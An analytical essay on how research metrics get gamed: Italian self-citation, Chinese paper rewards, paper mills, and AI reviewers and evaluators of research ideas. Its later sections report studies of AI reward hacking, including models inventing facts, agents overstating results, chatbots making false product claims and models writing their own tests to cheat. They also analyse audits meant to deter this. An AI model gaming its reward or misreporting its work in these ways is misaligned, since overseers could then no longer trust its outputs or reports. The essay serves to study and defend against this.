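Some universities responded to China's ban on cash rewards for papers by giving each paper a score and converting the scores into salary at the end of the year. A hundred points worth $10 each give the same incentive as $1,000 in cash. Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 indexed papers in 2020, though many must have been under way before the ban. According to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers*, the ministries wanted assessors to look at how innovative or useful the work was, but gave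 little practical guidance. Sixteen of China's 31 provincial-level governments issued their own documents, and Shu and colleagues found no alternative measure in any of them.

### Citing oneself in Italy

A 2010 law made national accreditation a condition for becoming an associate or full professor in Italy. Under rules published in June 2012, candidates in the sciences generally had to beat the median for professors already at the rank they sought on two of three measures: papers, citations and the h-index. (A researcher has an h-index of 10 if ten of their papers have at least ten citations each.) Self-citations counted, so a candidate who was ten citations short could write two more papers and cite five of their old ones in each.

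Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, compared Italy with ten other rich countries. They measured "inwardness", the share of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with an author in the same country. (For joint papers, citations from the co-authors' countries count too.) These are the changes in percentage points:

| Country | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
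|---|---|---|
| Italy | +1.8 | +8.3 |
| Germany | +1.7 | +5.5 |
| United Kingdom | +1.5 | +4.4 |
| France | +1.6 | +2.7 |
| Average of the ten other countries | +1.2 | +3.6 |

Inwardness rose faster everywhere in the later period, but the increase sped up by 6.5 points in Italy and 2.4 in the other countries. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields. The change began around 2010, slightly before the rules, but the rules could still have caused it, because a researcher who starts citing themselves in 2012 adds citations to their papers from 2010.

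Baccini and colleagues blame strategic citation, in which researchers cite their own work or form "citation clubs" whose members cite one another. They reject international collaboration as an explanation because it did not rise unusually in Italy. Italian researchers may also have moved to narrower topics with fewer foreign readers. Baccini and colleagues have no direct evidence against this, but think it implausible that it happened in most fields at once. The new rules could also have encouraged such a shift in work.

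Data on individual scientists make the link between self-citation and promotion more convincing. Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues followed 886 Italian scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014 (*Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*). In managerial engineering, self-citations rose by 179 percent among assistant professors, 91 percent among associate professors and 43 percent among full professors, who had no further promotion to seek. Self-citations did not rise significantly in applied economics, where the rules did not take citations into account.

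*The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) found a much smaller effect among 15,037 professors in the sciences. After adjusting for factors such as how many earlier papers each professor had available to cite, self-citation rose by 9.5 percent from 2008–2012 to 2013–2017. The earlier rate was 1.74 self-citations per paper, so this is roughly one more for every six papers. Self-citation rose by 15 percent among those who still lacked accreditation and by 3 percent among associate professors who had just obtained it. But 41 percent of professors did not increase their rate, and only 22 people had extreme increases.

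Abramo and colleagues also object to inwardness as a measure. It can rise even when self-citation falls, if foreigners cite the country less, and it covers researchers who never sought accreditation. But their own measure can't detect citation clubs. The two results may be compatible. In a Norwegian study they cite, authors citing themselves accounted for 11 percent of all citations. If Italy was similar, a 9.5 percent increase in self-citation would add only about one percentage point to inwardness. The other three points could come from citation clubs or have an innocent cause.

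Two engineers, D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), defended the system in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*. They found that most of Italy's 2,303 most-cited scientists cited themselves about as much as their German, French and Japanese counterparts. About 2 percent of the Italians cited themselves at least as often as others cited them, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 percent in five other countries. This is reassuring about top scientists, but they had the least reason to game the thresholds because they could pass them anyway.

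I think the rules probably caused a good part of the rise in self-citations, since it was largest where the need for citations was greatest. *The practice of self-citations* (2019) reports a stronger causal link to the rules in 10 of 24 disciplines. Some of the extra self-citations, however, may credit earlier work that professors used to leave out. The pattern may also extend beyond Italy. In *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, Baccini and Petrovich (2023) found unusual trends in 12 of 50 countries, and all 12 had direct or indirect incentives for citations.

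### Citation rings and paper mills

A citation club that deliberately trades citations is also called a citation ring. Rings are hard to count because each citation looks normal by itself. In 2024 the data company Clarivate excluded more than 2,000 candidates from its annual list of highly cited researchers, but its reasons included implausibly large numbers of papers as well as suspicious citations.

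Paper mills are companies that sell finished papers or places on author lists, so their products are false evidence of the buyer's research from the start. Adam Day, who develops software to detect them, estimated for *Nature* in 2023 that about 70,000 papers published in 2022, or 1.5 to 2 percent of that year's total, closely resembled known paper-mill products. Journals retracted more than 10,000 papers in 2023, most of them from one publisher, Hindawi.

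In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (2025), Reese Richardson and colleagues found that the number of suspected paper-mill products was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole took about 15 years to double. Part of that growth may come from better detection, since the study relied on papers that somebody had already flagged.

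Retraction counts are a poor guide to where fraud happens. China accounted for 24 percent of the retractions in 2020, according to Shu and colleagues, but it also published almost a quarter of the world's papers. The counts also depend on whether journals investigate, so a country whose journals never do would have no retractions, however much fraud occurred there.

### When AI writes and reviews papers

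AI makes it cheaper to write a paper and also cheaper to review one without reading it closely. Liu and colleagues model how each change could encourage the other. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted. Reviewers choose between careful checking and judging by cheap signs of quality. If $x$ is the share of authors who aim for acceptance and $y$ the share of reviews that rely on cheap signs, the advantages of those two choices are

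$$D_{\text{author}} = \alpha + \beta y, \qquad D_{\text{reviewer}} = \gamma + \kappa x$$

When $\beta$ is positive, superficial reviewing makes it more rewarding to write papers aimed at acceptance. When $\kappa$ is positive, those papers add to reviewers' workload and make superficial reviewing more tempting. People gradually switch to whichever choice rewards them more.

In one numerical example, an author gains 1 from acceptance, and loses 0.2 by doing exploratory research or 0.1 by doing acceptance-oriented research. Careful reviewers accept 65 percent of exploratory papers and 45 percent of acceptance-oriented papers. Superficial reviewers accept 45 percent of exploratory papers and 65 percent of acceptance-oriented papers.

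| Author's expected gain | All reviews careful | All reviews superficial |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory research | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Acceptance-oriented research | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Authors are better off aiming for acceptance rather than exploration once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial, and reviewers are better off being superficial once more than half of authors aim for acceptance. The community therefore ends up in one of two stable states, depending on where it starts and how fast each group adapts. Both states have the same acceptance rate, 65 percent, so counting publications would not show which one a community is in. But if an acceptance-oriented paper has 60 percent of the scientific value of an exploratory one, total value is 40 percent lower in the state where authors aim for acceptance.

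Faster writing alone can cause the decline. If AI lets acceptance-oriented authors write two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one, they gain 0.70 while the exploratory author gains 0.45, even when every reviewer is careful.

Liu and colleagues derive the two stable states, but they assume the loss of value. If acceptance-oriented papers were worth 20 percent more than exploratory ones, the same behaviour would benefit science. They also chose the numbers for illustration, so the model shows how a decline could happen but isn't evidence that one has begun.

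In one test, AI agents wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of them. Some of those reviewers raised doubts about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough to accept. Some human authors have also put text in their manuscripts to influence AI reviewers.

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona and colleagues, 2024) estimated that reviewers used AI to help write at least 15.8 percent of the reviews for a large AI conference. When an AI-assisted reviewer and an unassisted one gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4 percent of the time. A change in the spread of scores could matter more than this small rise. If AI-assisted reviewers gave every paper a 5 or a 6 while others used the whole scale from 1 to 10, the others would effectively decide which papers got in. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content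 at Scale* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) found that reviews with more signs of AI text were more similar to the other reviews of the same paper, but this finding is about wording, not scores.

### Which defences work?

Using several measures helps only if people can't raise them all in the same way. Italy used three, but candidates had to do well on only two, and self-citation raised both the citation count and the h-index. Baccini and colleagues conclude that multiple indicators do not prevent gaming, but I think Italy's experience shows only that two measures of the same thing offer little protection.

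Excluding self-citations is easy, and both Seeber and colleagues and D'Antuono and Ciavarella recommend it. It would not stop citation rings, so Seeber and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to repeated citations from the same author. It also would not remove the whole benefit of citing oneself. The Norwegian study found that each self-citation was associated with about three extra citations from other people after five years, perhaps because it drew attention to the paper.

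Audits work best against false signals, because an institution can punish them. If a fake paper earns $3,000 and exposure costs its author $100,000, a 3 percent chance of exposure makes faking a bad bet. An institution can't reasonably punish a scientist for choosing safe topics, so audits have to deter shifted work by changing which papers succeed, and that takes many more audits. In the example from Liu and colleagues, a community where all reviewing has become superficial recovers reliably only if outside experts carefully assess more than 75 percent of submissions. A large AI conference received 19,525 submissions for 2026, so experts would have to assess over 14,600 of them. The alternative is to pay reviewers enough to make up for the time careful reviewing takes.

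The best field evidence on audits comes from road building. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken randomly chose some Indonesian villages and told them that government auditors would certainly check their road projects, when the usual chance was 4 percent. The audits reduced false accounting, and missing spending fell by eight percentage points. But officials gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors weren't checking.

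Auditors' accuracy also depends on what they can see. In a test of papers by AI research systems, also cited by Liu and colleagues, auditors who had only the manuscript correctly judged whether the research had hidden faults 53.7 percent of the time. With the code and records of the work, they were right 81.5 percent of the time.

An evaluator can also keep the test data secret, as Netflix did in its contest. Hiding the criteria is riskier. Economic theory suggests that people may spread their effort more evenly when they don't know which tasks will count. But they may also stop trusting the evaluator, as John Harrison did when the Board of Longitude added conditions after the trial of his watch.

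The alternative to counting is to have experts read the work, but impact case studies show that people write to please experts too. Italy's committees of five experts generally saw only candidates who had already passed the thresholds, which kept out good scientists with too few citations. Italy adopted its measures partly to curb favouritism in appointments, and many Chinese researchers considered publication counts fairer than reviewers who might favour their friends. Returning to expert judgement would remove the reason to inflate citations, but it could bring back favouritism.

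## Can AI evaluators predict the long-run value of research?

Developers can train an AI evaluator to recognise valuable research by using papers from ten years ago, whose later reception is already known. The usual method is to train a model to predict how many citations old papers received, then use it to score new ideas.

Li and Jacobson trained their citation model, MIRAI, on papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals publish them. They collected almost 3 million papers and trained the model using only the citation data available by early 2021. The model received each earlier paper's title, abstract and date, and learned to predict its citations after one, two, three, four and five years. A paper from the summer of 2018 had only its one-year and two-year counts by early 2021, so the model learned from just those two. MIRAI then ranked papers posted in the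 first months of 2021, and Li and Jacobson compared its ranking with the citations those papers received over the next five years.

The rank correlation was 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If the scores behind both rankings roughly follow bell curves, this means picking the more-cited of two random papers about 72 percent of the time. The correlation fell to 0.47 for PageRank, which gives more weight to citations from influential papers.

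Review scores at the US National Institutes of Health were much worse than MIRAI at predicting which work would be cited more, but those reviewers were comparing good applications with each other. MIRAI ranked geometry papers together with machine learning papers, so a model that used only each field's typical citation count would have done better than chance. Li and Jacobson chose not to adjust for field because the available field labels were too coarse.

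MIRAI may also have had some information about which topics became popular after 2021, because it processes each paper with another program, which NVIDIA built from a language model trained on text from well after that year. A second test, on 62,555 papers from early 2024, is less exposed to this problem. In that test, MIRAI's correlation with citations two years later was 0.58, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4o, which received the same titles and abstracts but no special training.

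### Telling a good idea from a popular topic

Two other projects trained models on ideas instead of abstracts. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, and *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used recent AI papers. Both had a language model extract the idea from each paper and leave out the results, so the evaluator couldn't read that the method had worked.

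| System | What it predicts | Papers in the test | Best rival | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Jacobson | Ranking by citations after two years | Later than the training papers | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Kale and colleagues | Which of five bands of yearly citations a paper falls in | From the same years as the training papers | 27.7% | 48.0% |
| Xin and colleagues | Which of two similar papers has more citations | Later than the training papers | 60.6% | 72.4% |

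Kale and colleagues' model sorted papers into five bands, from almost no citations a year to 40 or more. It chose the right band for 48 percent of papers, compared with about 20 percent for guessing, and was within one band for 91 percent. These results are weak evidence that the model can forecast, because the papers were divided into training and test sets without regard to date. The model could learn from papers of 2020 that a topic had become popular, and then "predict" the success of a 2018 paper on that topic, which a funder in 2018 could not have done.

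Xin and colleagues ran the best test of whether a model can predict citations from more than the popularity of a topic. For each pair of papers, the model had to pick the one that was cited more. The two papers covered nearly the same subject, came out within three months of each other and did not cite each other. The more cited paper had at least 30 citations, and at least twice as many per day as the other. The best of 23 existing evaluators was right 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 58.8 percent of the time. The researchers' own model, IdeaReward, reached 72.4 percent after training on 19,670 pairs, many of them from earlier papers.

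That is evidence that the text of an idea contains some information about its later reception. It is weaker evidence about long-run value, because none of the papers was more than about 18 months old. The pairs also leave out close calls, where funders most need help.

Being good at predicting citations also didn't make a model good at predicting reviewers' opinions. SciJudge, which was trained on citation data, was the best of the rivals at predicting citations, but it identified which of two papers a conference had accepted only 51.6 percent of the time. IdeaReward, which was trained on both citations and reviewers' opinions, did so 67.8 percent of the time.

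The evaluators never saw the results, but all of these ideas came from finished papers. By the time authors write a paper, they have dropped the parts that failed and described the rest in light of what they found. A real proposal comes before the research, so an evaluator that works on ideas taken from papers may do worse on proposals.

### Using the forecast as a reward

Once a model can score ideas, a developer can train a second model to produce ideas that score well. Kale and colleagues gave theirs a research goal and had it write four ideas. The reward model gave each idea between 0 and 5 points, and the training procedure compared each score with the average of its group:

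$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_j$ is the idea's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the four scores. If the scores are 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0, the values of $A$ are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes ideas like the first more likely and ideas like the last less likely. Because scores are compared only within the group, training reinforces the best of four poor ideas as strongly as the best of four good ones.

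To check the result, Kale and colleagues asked three OpenAI models whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the real paper's idea.

| AI judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.5% impactful | 19.9% impactful |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 81.8% |

All three judges preferred the trained model's ideas, but they differed by a factor of four on how many of those ideas were any good. No scientist rated the ideas, and nobody tried them out.

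One of the examples gives a reason to be suspicious of the scores. Asked for a way to detect fake faces in security systems, the trained model described a design and added that it achieved "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets", although nobody had run the experiment. The judge still counted the idea as impactful and praised its technical detail. Highly cited papers usually report success, so a model may learn to sound like them, which would raise its score without improving its ideas.

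Li and Jacobson used their scores more cautiously, only to choose among ideas. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, generated 32 candidate ideas by combining an influential older paper with a promising new one. MIRAI then picked the candidate with the highest predicted impact. Li and Jacobson stopped at 32 because, with many more candidates, the top-scoring idea might be one that MIRAI had overrated.

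GPT-5.4, acting as judge, preferred MIRAI's choices to unselected ideas by 48 percent to 36, with the rest tied. But it preferred Claude Haiku's choices to MIRAI's by 62 percent to 22. When MIRAI judged the same pairs, it favoured its own choices 96 percent of the time, which was inevitable because it had selected them. GPT-5.4 may be the better judge, or it may share Claude Haiku's preferences because both learned from similar text. Someone would have to carry out the proposed research to find out which explanation is right.

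### Checking ideas against what happened next

Jiang (2026), in *HINDSIGHT*, found a way to compare ideas with real events without carrying them out. A language model proposed 200 research ideas on ten AI topics, supposedly as of June 2023. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the following 30 months for close matches. Each matching paper $p$ is worth

$$h(p) = 0.6\,c(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

where $c$ is its citations as a fraction of the most-cited paper's, and $v$ is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 otherwise. An idea gets the score of its best match. If that is a leading-conference paper with a tenth of the top paper's citations, the idea scores 0.46. An idea with no match scores zero.

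Half the ideas came from a system that could search the earlier literature, and half from the same language model without search. An AI judge also rated every idea from 1 to 10.

| | With literature search | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Ideas that matched a later paper | 81% | 42% |
| AI judge's overall rating | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| AI judge's novelty rating | 6.68 | 7.11 |

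HindSight shows a large difference where the judge found none. Among the ideas that used the literature, those the judge rated more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29), while those it rated more feasible tended to score higher (0.25). Jiang concludes that AI judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. For instance, one proposal for a game-theoretic framework matched nothing, though the judge gave it 8 out of 10.

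Some of the matches may not be real predictions, however, because the language model's knowledge cutoff was December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. Jiang's example of a success is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators. The IP-Adapter paper, which has 1,397 citations, came out in August 2023, so the model may have seen it in training. Both systems used the same model, so memorization alone doesn't explain the difference between their scores.

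The score also depends less on citations than the formula suggests. The median idea in the better group scored 0.403, and 0.4 of that is almost certainly the conference bonus. A typical success therefore shows that somebody published similar work at a leading conference, but not that the work had much influence. The matching program compares general subject matter, so an idea in a crowded area also has more chances to match.

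HindSight's biggest weakness is that it misses ideas nobody else pursued. Benjamini and Hochberg needed six years to get their method for limiting false discoveries published. If nobody else had published anything similar in the first 30 months, HindSight would have given the idea a score of zero. Yet ideas that nobody else is about to have are the ones with the greatest counterfactual impact. HindSight gives high scores to ideas that other people published anyway, so acting on one of them might have gained only a few months.

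For the same reason, the negative correlation with novelty doesn't prove the judge was wrong. Original ideas should match fewer papers from the next two and a half years. Vague ideas also match few papers, so HindSight doesn't distinguish them from original ones.

### Do AI ideas land in less promising areas?

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, avoided the zeros by scoring each idea on the citations of similar earlier papers. They used AI to generate 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields, each starting from five real papers. An idea's score was the average number of citations, adjusted for research area and year, of the 20 most similar earlier papers in the same area. The AI ideas averaged 0.387, 21 percent lower than the 0.492 average for later human papers that had cited the starting papers.

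They also tested this proxy on 16,500 human papers whose citations they knew. The correlation between a paper's own citations and its neighbours' was only 0.155. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, choosing the paper with the better neighbours would identify the more-cited of two papers about 55 percent of the time. Because the comparison averaged over thousands of ideas, the difference between 0.387 and 0.492 is unlikely to be due to chance. The result supports the claim that these AI ideas were closer to less-cited papers. It leaves open whether the ideas themselves would have earned fewer citations, because a larger sample reduces random error but doesn't make neighbours' citations a better measure of an idea's own.

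The size of the gap is also doubtful. The scores are logarithms measured from the average paper in the area, so "21 percent lower" does not mean 21 percent fewer citations. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a difference of 0.105 corresponds to about 10 percent fewer. Tang and Yang also give conflicting descriptions of whether they scored the human papers by their neighbours or by their own citations. If they used the papers' own citations, the comparison is not like for like. The overall AI average is also lower than the average for each of the five agent systems they tested, which ranged from 0.411 to 0.427. That is odd unless they weighted the averages differently.

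This weakness may be limited mainly to small models. Four of the five language models were open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The fifth, GPT-5.4, scored 0.472, about the same as the 0.464 for people, but Tang and Yang could afford to test it only on a small sample from 2022.

Their evidence that AI narrows research is more convincing and does not depend on citations. Within an area, AI ideas were more alike than human papers, and GPT-5.4's were the most alike. Only 10.5 percent of the AI ideas included a question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4 percent included a new method. An evaluator that scores ideas one at a time would miss this narrowing, because each of a thousand similar ideas can look reasonable on its own.

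### Judges that rarely say no

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison between AI judges and scientists. The researchers took puzzles from recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had 26 language models propose hypotheses, and asked the papers' authors to rate the hypotheses. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

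Three AI judges rated hypotheses on the same scale as the scientists, and none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or the chance of being true. The scientists gave weak ideas very low marks, while the AI judges rated nearly everything as fairly good. Telling the judges to use the extremes of the scale hardly helped. Two of them also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, one by 7.3 to 6.2 and the other by 6.7 to 4.4. The judges were 2025 models, so newer ones may be stricter.

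The models also rarely proposed that something has no effect. Scientists rarely do either, proposing it in only 0.8 percent of the papers. But for 90.6 percent of those papers, none of the models proposed it.

Judges that never reject anything are of little use to funders, who have to turn down most proposals. They are also of little use for producing training rewards, which have to differ between good and bad ideas.

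Giving an AI evaluator access to the literature does not reliably fix this. Xin and colleagues disguised 50 published ideas and asked four AI evaluators whether they were new. Each evaluator wrongly called at least 42 percent of the ideas novel, and one called all 50 novel even though it had found the original paper in 80 percent of cases.

Training on experts' ratings works better. Bao and colleagues trained a model that correctly predicted 69 percent of the time which of two hypotheses a biologist would call more novel. In a different task, independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61 percent of the time. But the model learned what scientists like, and the scientists in the survey preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work.

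### Judging whole research projects

A good evaluator should be able to judge what an AI agent does with an idea, as well as the idea itself. Blind peer review is a poor test, because a developer can submit fifty AI-written papers and announce only the one that is accepted. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. The authors had spent months on the same questions, and the agents could not look up the answers because the papers were unpublished.

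Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

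In this case, the agents sent their drafts for AI review dozens of times and never got an acceptance. The AI reviewers made many of the criticisms that the human authors later made, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A lack of good feedback therefore doesn't fully explain the failures, and a better evaluator might not have rescued either project. The human authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approaches, but it is hard to attribute such low grades to taste. Still, this evidence comes from only two projects.

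In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI chose a question with a measurable answer, whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best agent achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after experiments costing thousands of dollars, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Rerunning the agents' methods would have kept an evaluator from being misled by the write-ups. This kind of test stops working once models have read about the human method, because they no longer have to invent it.

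METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared how they perform on tasks with checkable answers and tasks that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring these arguments resembles evaluating research, because no program can check the answer and years may pass before anyone agrees on it.

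In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which is built from benchmark scores.

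## Which lessons carry over to evaluators of long-horizon AI work?

An AI developer, unlike a prize committee, can run the work again with one part removed. With three AI agents, a developer could test all seven possible groups and get the results that Shapley's rule for dividing credit requires. Results vary between runs, so each group might need twenty runs, or 140 in total. Ten agents form 1,023 groups, so the developer would have to test only a sample of them.

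Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did a simple version of this with single answers. They trained small language models with a reward model and checked the answers with two better reward models. By the end of training, 41 to 66 percent of the gain in reward was unearned, meaning the better models did not confirm it. To find the sources of the unearned reward, they removed one habit at a time from the answers and scored them again. Formatting such as bullet points accounted for 35 percent of it in one pairing of model and reward model, but at most 4 percent with a different reward model.

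Reruns still can't show whether a rival laboratory outside the experiment was about to find the same method.

AI also produces far more work to judge. One training run by Wang and colleagues needed 307,200 scores, more than twice the number of reviews in the Norwegian study of four research funders. Training also searches for an evaluator's weaknesses much harder than people do. Wang and colleagues used two equally accurate reward models, neither of which could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained with it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97–100 percent of tests, up from 83–95 percent. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Models trained with it left 67–98 percent of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10–21 percent, and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. So a developer can't choose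 a safe evaluator by accuracy alone.

However, a developer can practice detecting when training exploits a judge's flaws. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge so they could see when training began to exploit them.

Advances, secure jobs and long awards help scientists partly because scientists have bills to pay. That reason doesn't carry over to AI models, which don't need income while they wait, so delay is a problem only for the developer. A model also has no reputation to lose, so a penalty works only if it changes the model's training or the decision to deploy it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economics of crime to AI, but it calls a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when training makes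 that behaviour more likely.

### Paying in stages as evidence arrives

Progress payments kept John Harrison working on his clocks for decades. For an AI agent, early rewards would instead provide feedback to learn from before the final result is known. A developer might give 20 points when experts approve a plan, 30 when someone reproduces the result and 50 if other researchers are using the method two years later.

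Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, tested something like the first stage. They had an AI model read published papers and extract research goals, each with a rubric listing ten things a good plan should include. They trained a second model to write plans without seeing the rubric, and a frozen copy of that second model used the rubric to grade them. Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans, and preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70 percent of the goals.

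Nobody carried out the plans, so the experiment can't show whether the preferred plans would have led to better research. In early experiments, the plans also grew much longer because a long plan has more chances to satisfy each item. Goel and colleagues had to limit their length.

When points are awarded in stages, the early ones can easily outweigh the late ones. If one project in fifty earns the last 50 points, that stage is worth one point on average, while the plan is worth up to 20, so training will mostly produce good plans. The developer could raise the last stage to 1,000 points, but then a few lucky projects would dominate the training. The last points would also come too late to train the model that wrote the plan, and could only help train a successor. Partial credit has worked where a program can check each part of a task, but the case for rewarding later use still rests only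 on an analogy with human prizes.

### Rescoring old work to correct the evaluator

The Nobel Prize for Johannes Fibiger's cancer research stands, although later experiments proved him wrong. A developer can make more use of later evidence by keeping old AI work, rescoring it when that evidence arrives, and retraining the evaluator on its mistakes.

An evaluator would have plenty of mistakes to learn from. Jiang checked an AI judge's ratings against later papers. Of the 100 ideas from the system with literature search, 23 did well despite a below-median rating, and 26 did badly despite a high one. But an evaluator retrained on those 26 might also learn to reject good ideas that nobody happened to pursue.

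Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoided the wait by simulating the outcome. They trained shopping chatbots that could see the features of each product, while the customer could not. In ordinary training, a simulated customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. In the alternative, the customer first learned whether the chosen product had the required feature. Liang and colleagues then tried both chatbots on 200 people:

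| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating once they knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit to them (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots equally at first. But training on immediate ratings had taught chatbots to make false claims, such as saying a television had 8K resolution when none on offer did. These claims earned nothing once the simulated customer saw what had arrived.

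Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation removes a chatbot's incentive to mislead, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product. I doubt this holds for research. A simulator has to take an idea as input to predict its outcome, so a model in training could learn which ideas the simulator overrates. And a simulator that could predict the next ten years of a field would already be the evaluator that developers lack. Liang and colleagues also say that longer chains of cause and effect will need a more adaptive method.

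Rescoring with real outcomes avoids this problem, but the evaluator always lags behind because it learns from the faults of older models. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that repeated rounds of feedback and training reduce unearned reward, with diminishing gains. That is encouraging, but those rounds did not involve waiting years to see how research turned out.

### Random deep audits

Audits reduced missing spending on Indonesian roads, and the theory behind them is simple. Suppose gaming earns an agent 10 points, and the developer examines a random 5 percent of its work closely enough to catch any gaming. An agent that games gains 10 points 95 percent of the time and pays the penalty the other 5 percent. The two balance when

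$$0.95 \times 10 = 0.05 \times 190$$

so the penalty must exceed 190 to deter gaming. If audits miss half the cases, the chance of being caught falls to 2.5 percent. Then 0.975 × 10 = 0.025 × 390, and the penalty must exceed 390.

| Share of work audited | Penalty needed if audits catch all gaming | Penalty needed if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 390 |
| 20% | 40 | 90 |

On this reasoning, a developer can save money by auditing rarely and punishing severely. Wang and colleagues tested this by varying the chance of an audit and the size of the fine while keeping their product the same. AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6 percent of the time without audits, 67.2 percent with a 2 percent chance of a fine of 50, and 71.4 percent with a 20 percent chance of a fine of 5. Frequent audits also put more accurate scores into training, which may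 explain part of their advantage. To check for this, Wang and colleagues ran audits without fines, but only at the 5 percent rate, where the judges preferred the trained model's answers 68.0 percent of the time.

Severe penalties can fail because a model doesn't calculate its expected loss. It changes only in response to the scores that training actually applies. As in the training on research ideas, these are often scores relative to a group of attempts at the same task, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight of sixteen attempts game the task and score 10, while the honest ones score 0, and an audit catches one of the eight:

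| Penalty | Caught attempt | Each uncaught gaming attempt | Each honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | −3.73 | +0.36 | +0.15 |
| 1,900 | −3.75 | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Multiplying the penalty by ten hardly changes the result for the caught attempt. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that this result can never fall below −3.75 in a group of sixteen. At a 5 percent audit rate, nobody is caught in two groups out of three, and every gaming attempt in those groups gets +0.97. Training in this example therefore still favours gaming on average, however large the penalty. If the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the threshold of 190 holds on average, but the rare caught attempt then dominates the update, which is the problem Wang and colleagues had with severe fines.

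Li and colleagues found that it matters which work the developer audits. Their model could cheat on programming problems by writing its own tests. When they randomly audited a third of the accepted answers, 36 to 56 percent of all answers were cheats by the end of training, against 53 percent with no audits. When they kept the same penalty but first audited the problems with the fewest passing attempts, cheating fell almost to zero with about half as many audits. This is again because each attempt is scored against the others in its group. A cheat that is the only one of sixteen attempts to pass gets +3.75, but a cheat gets only +0.97 if eight of the sixteen pass.

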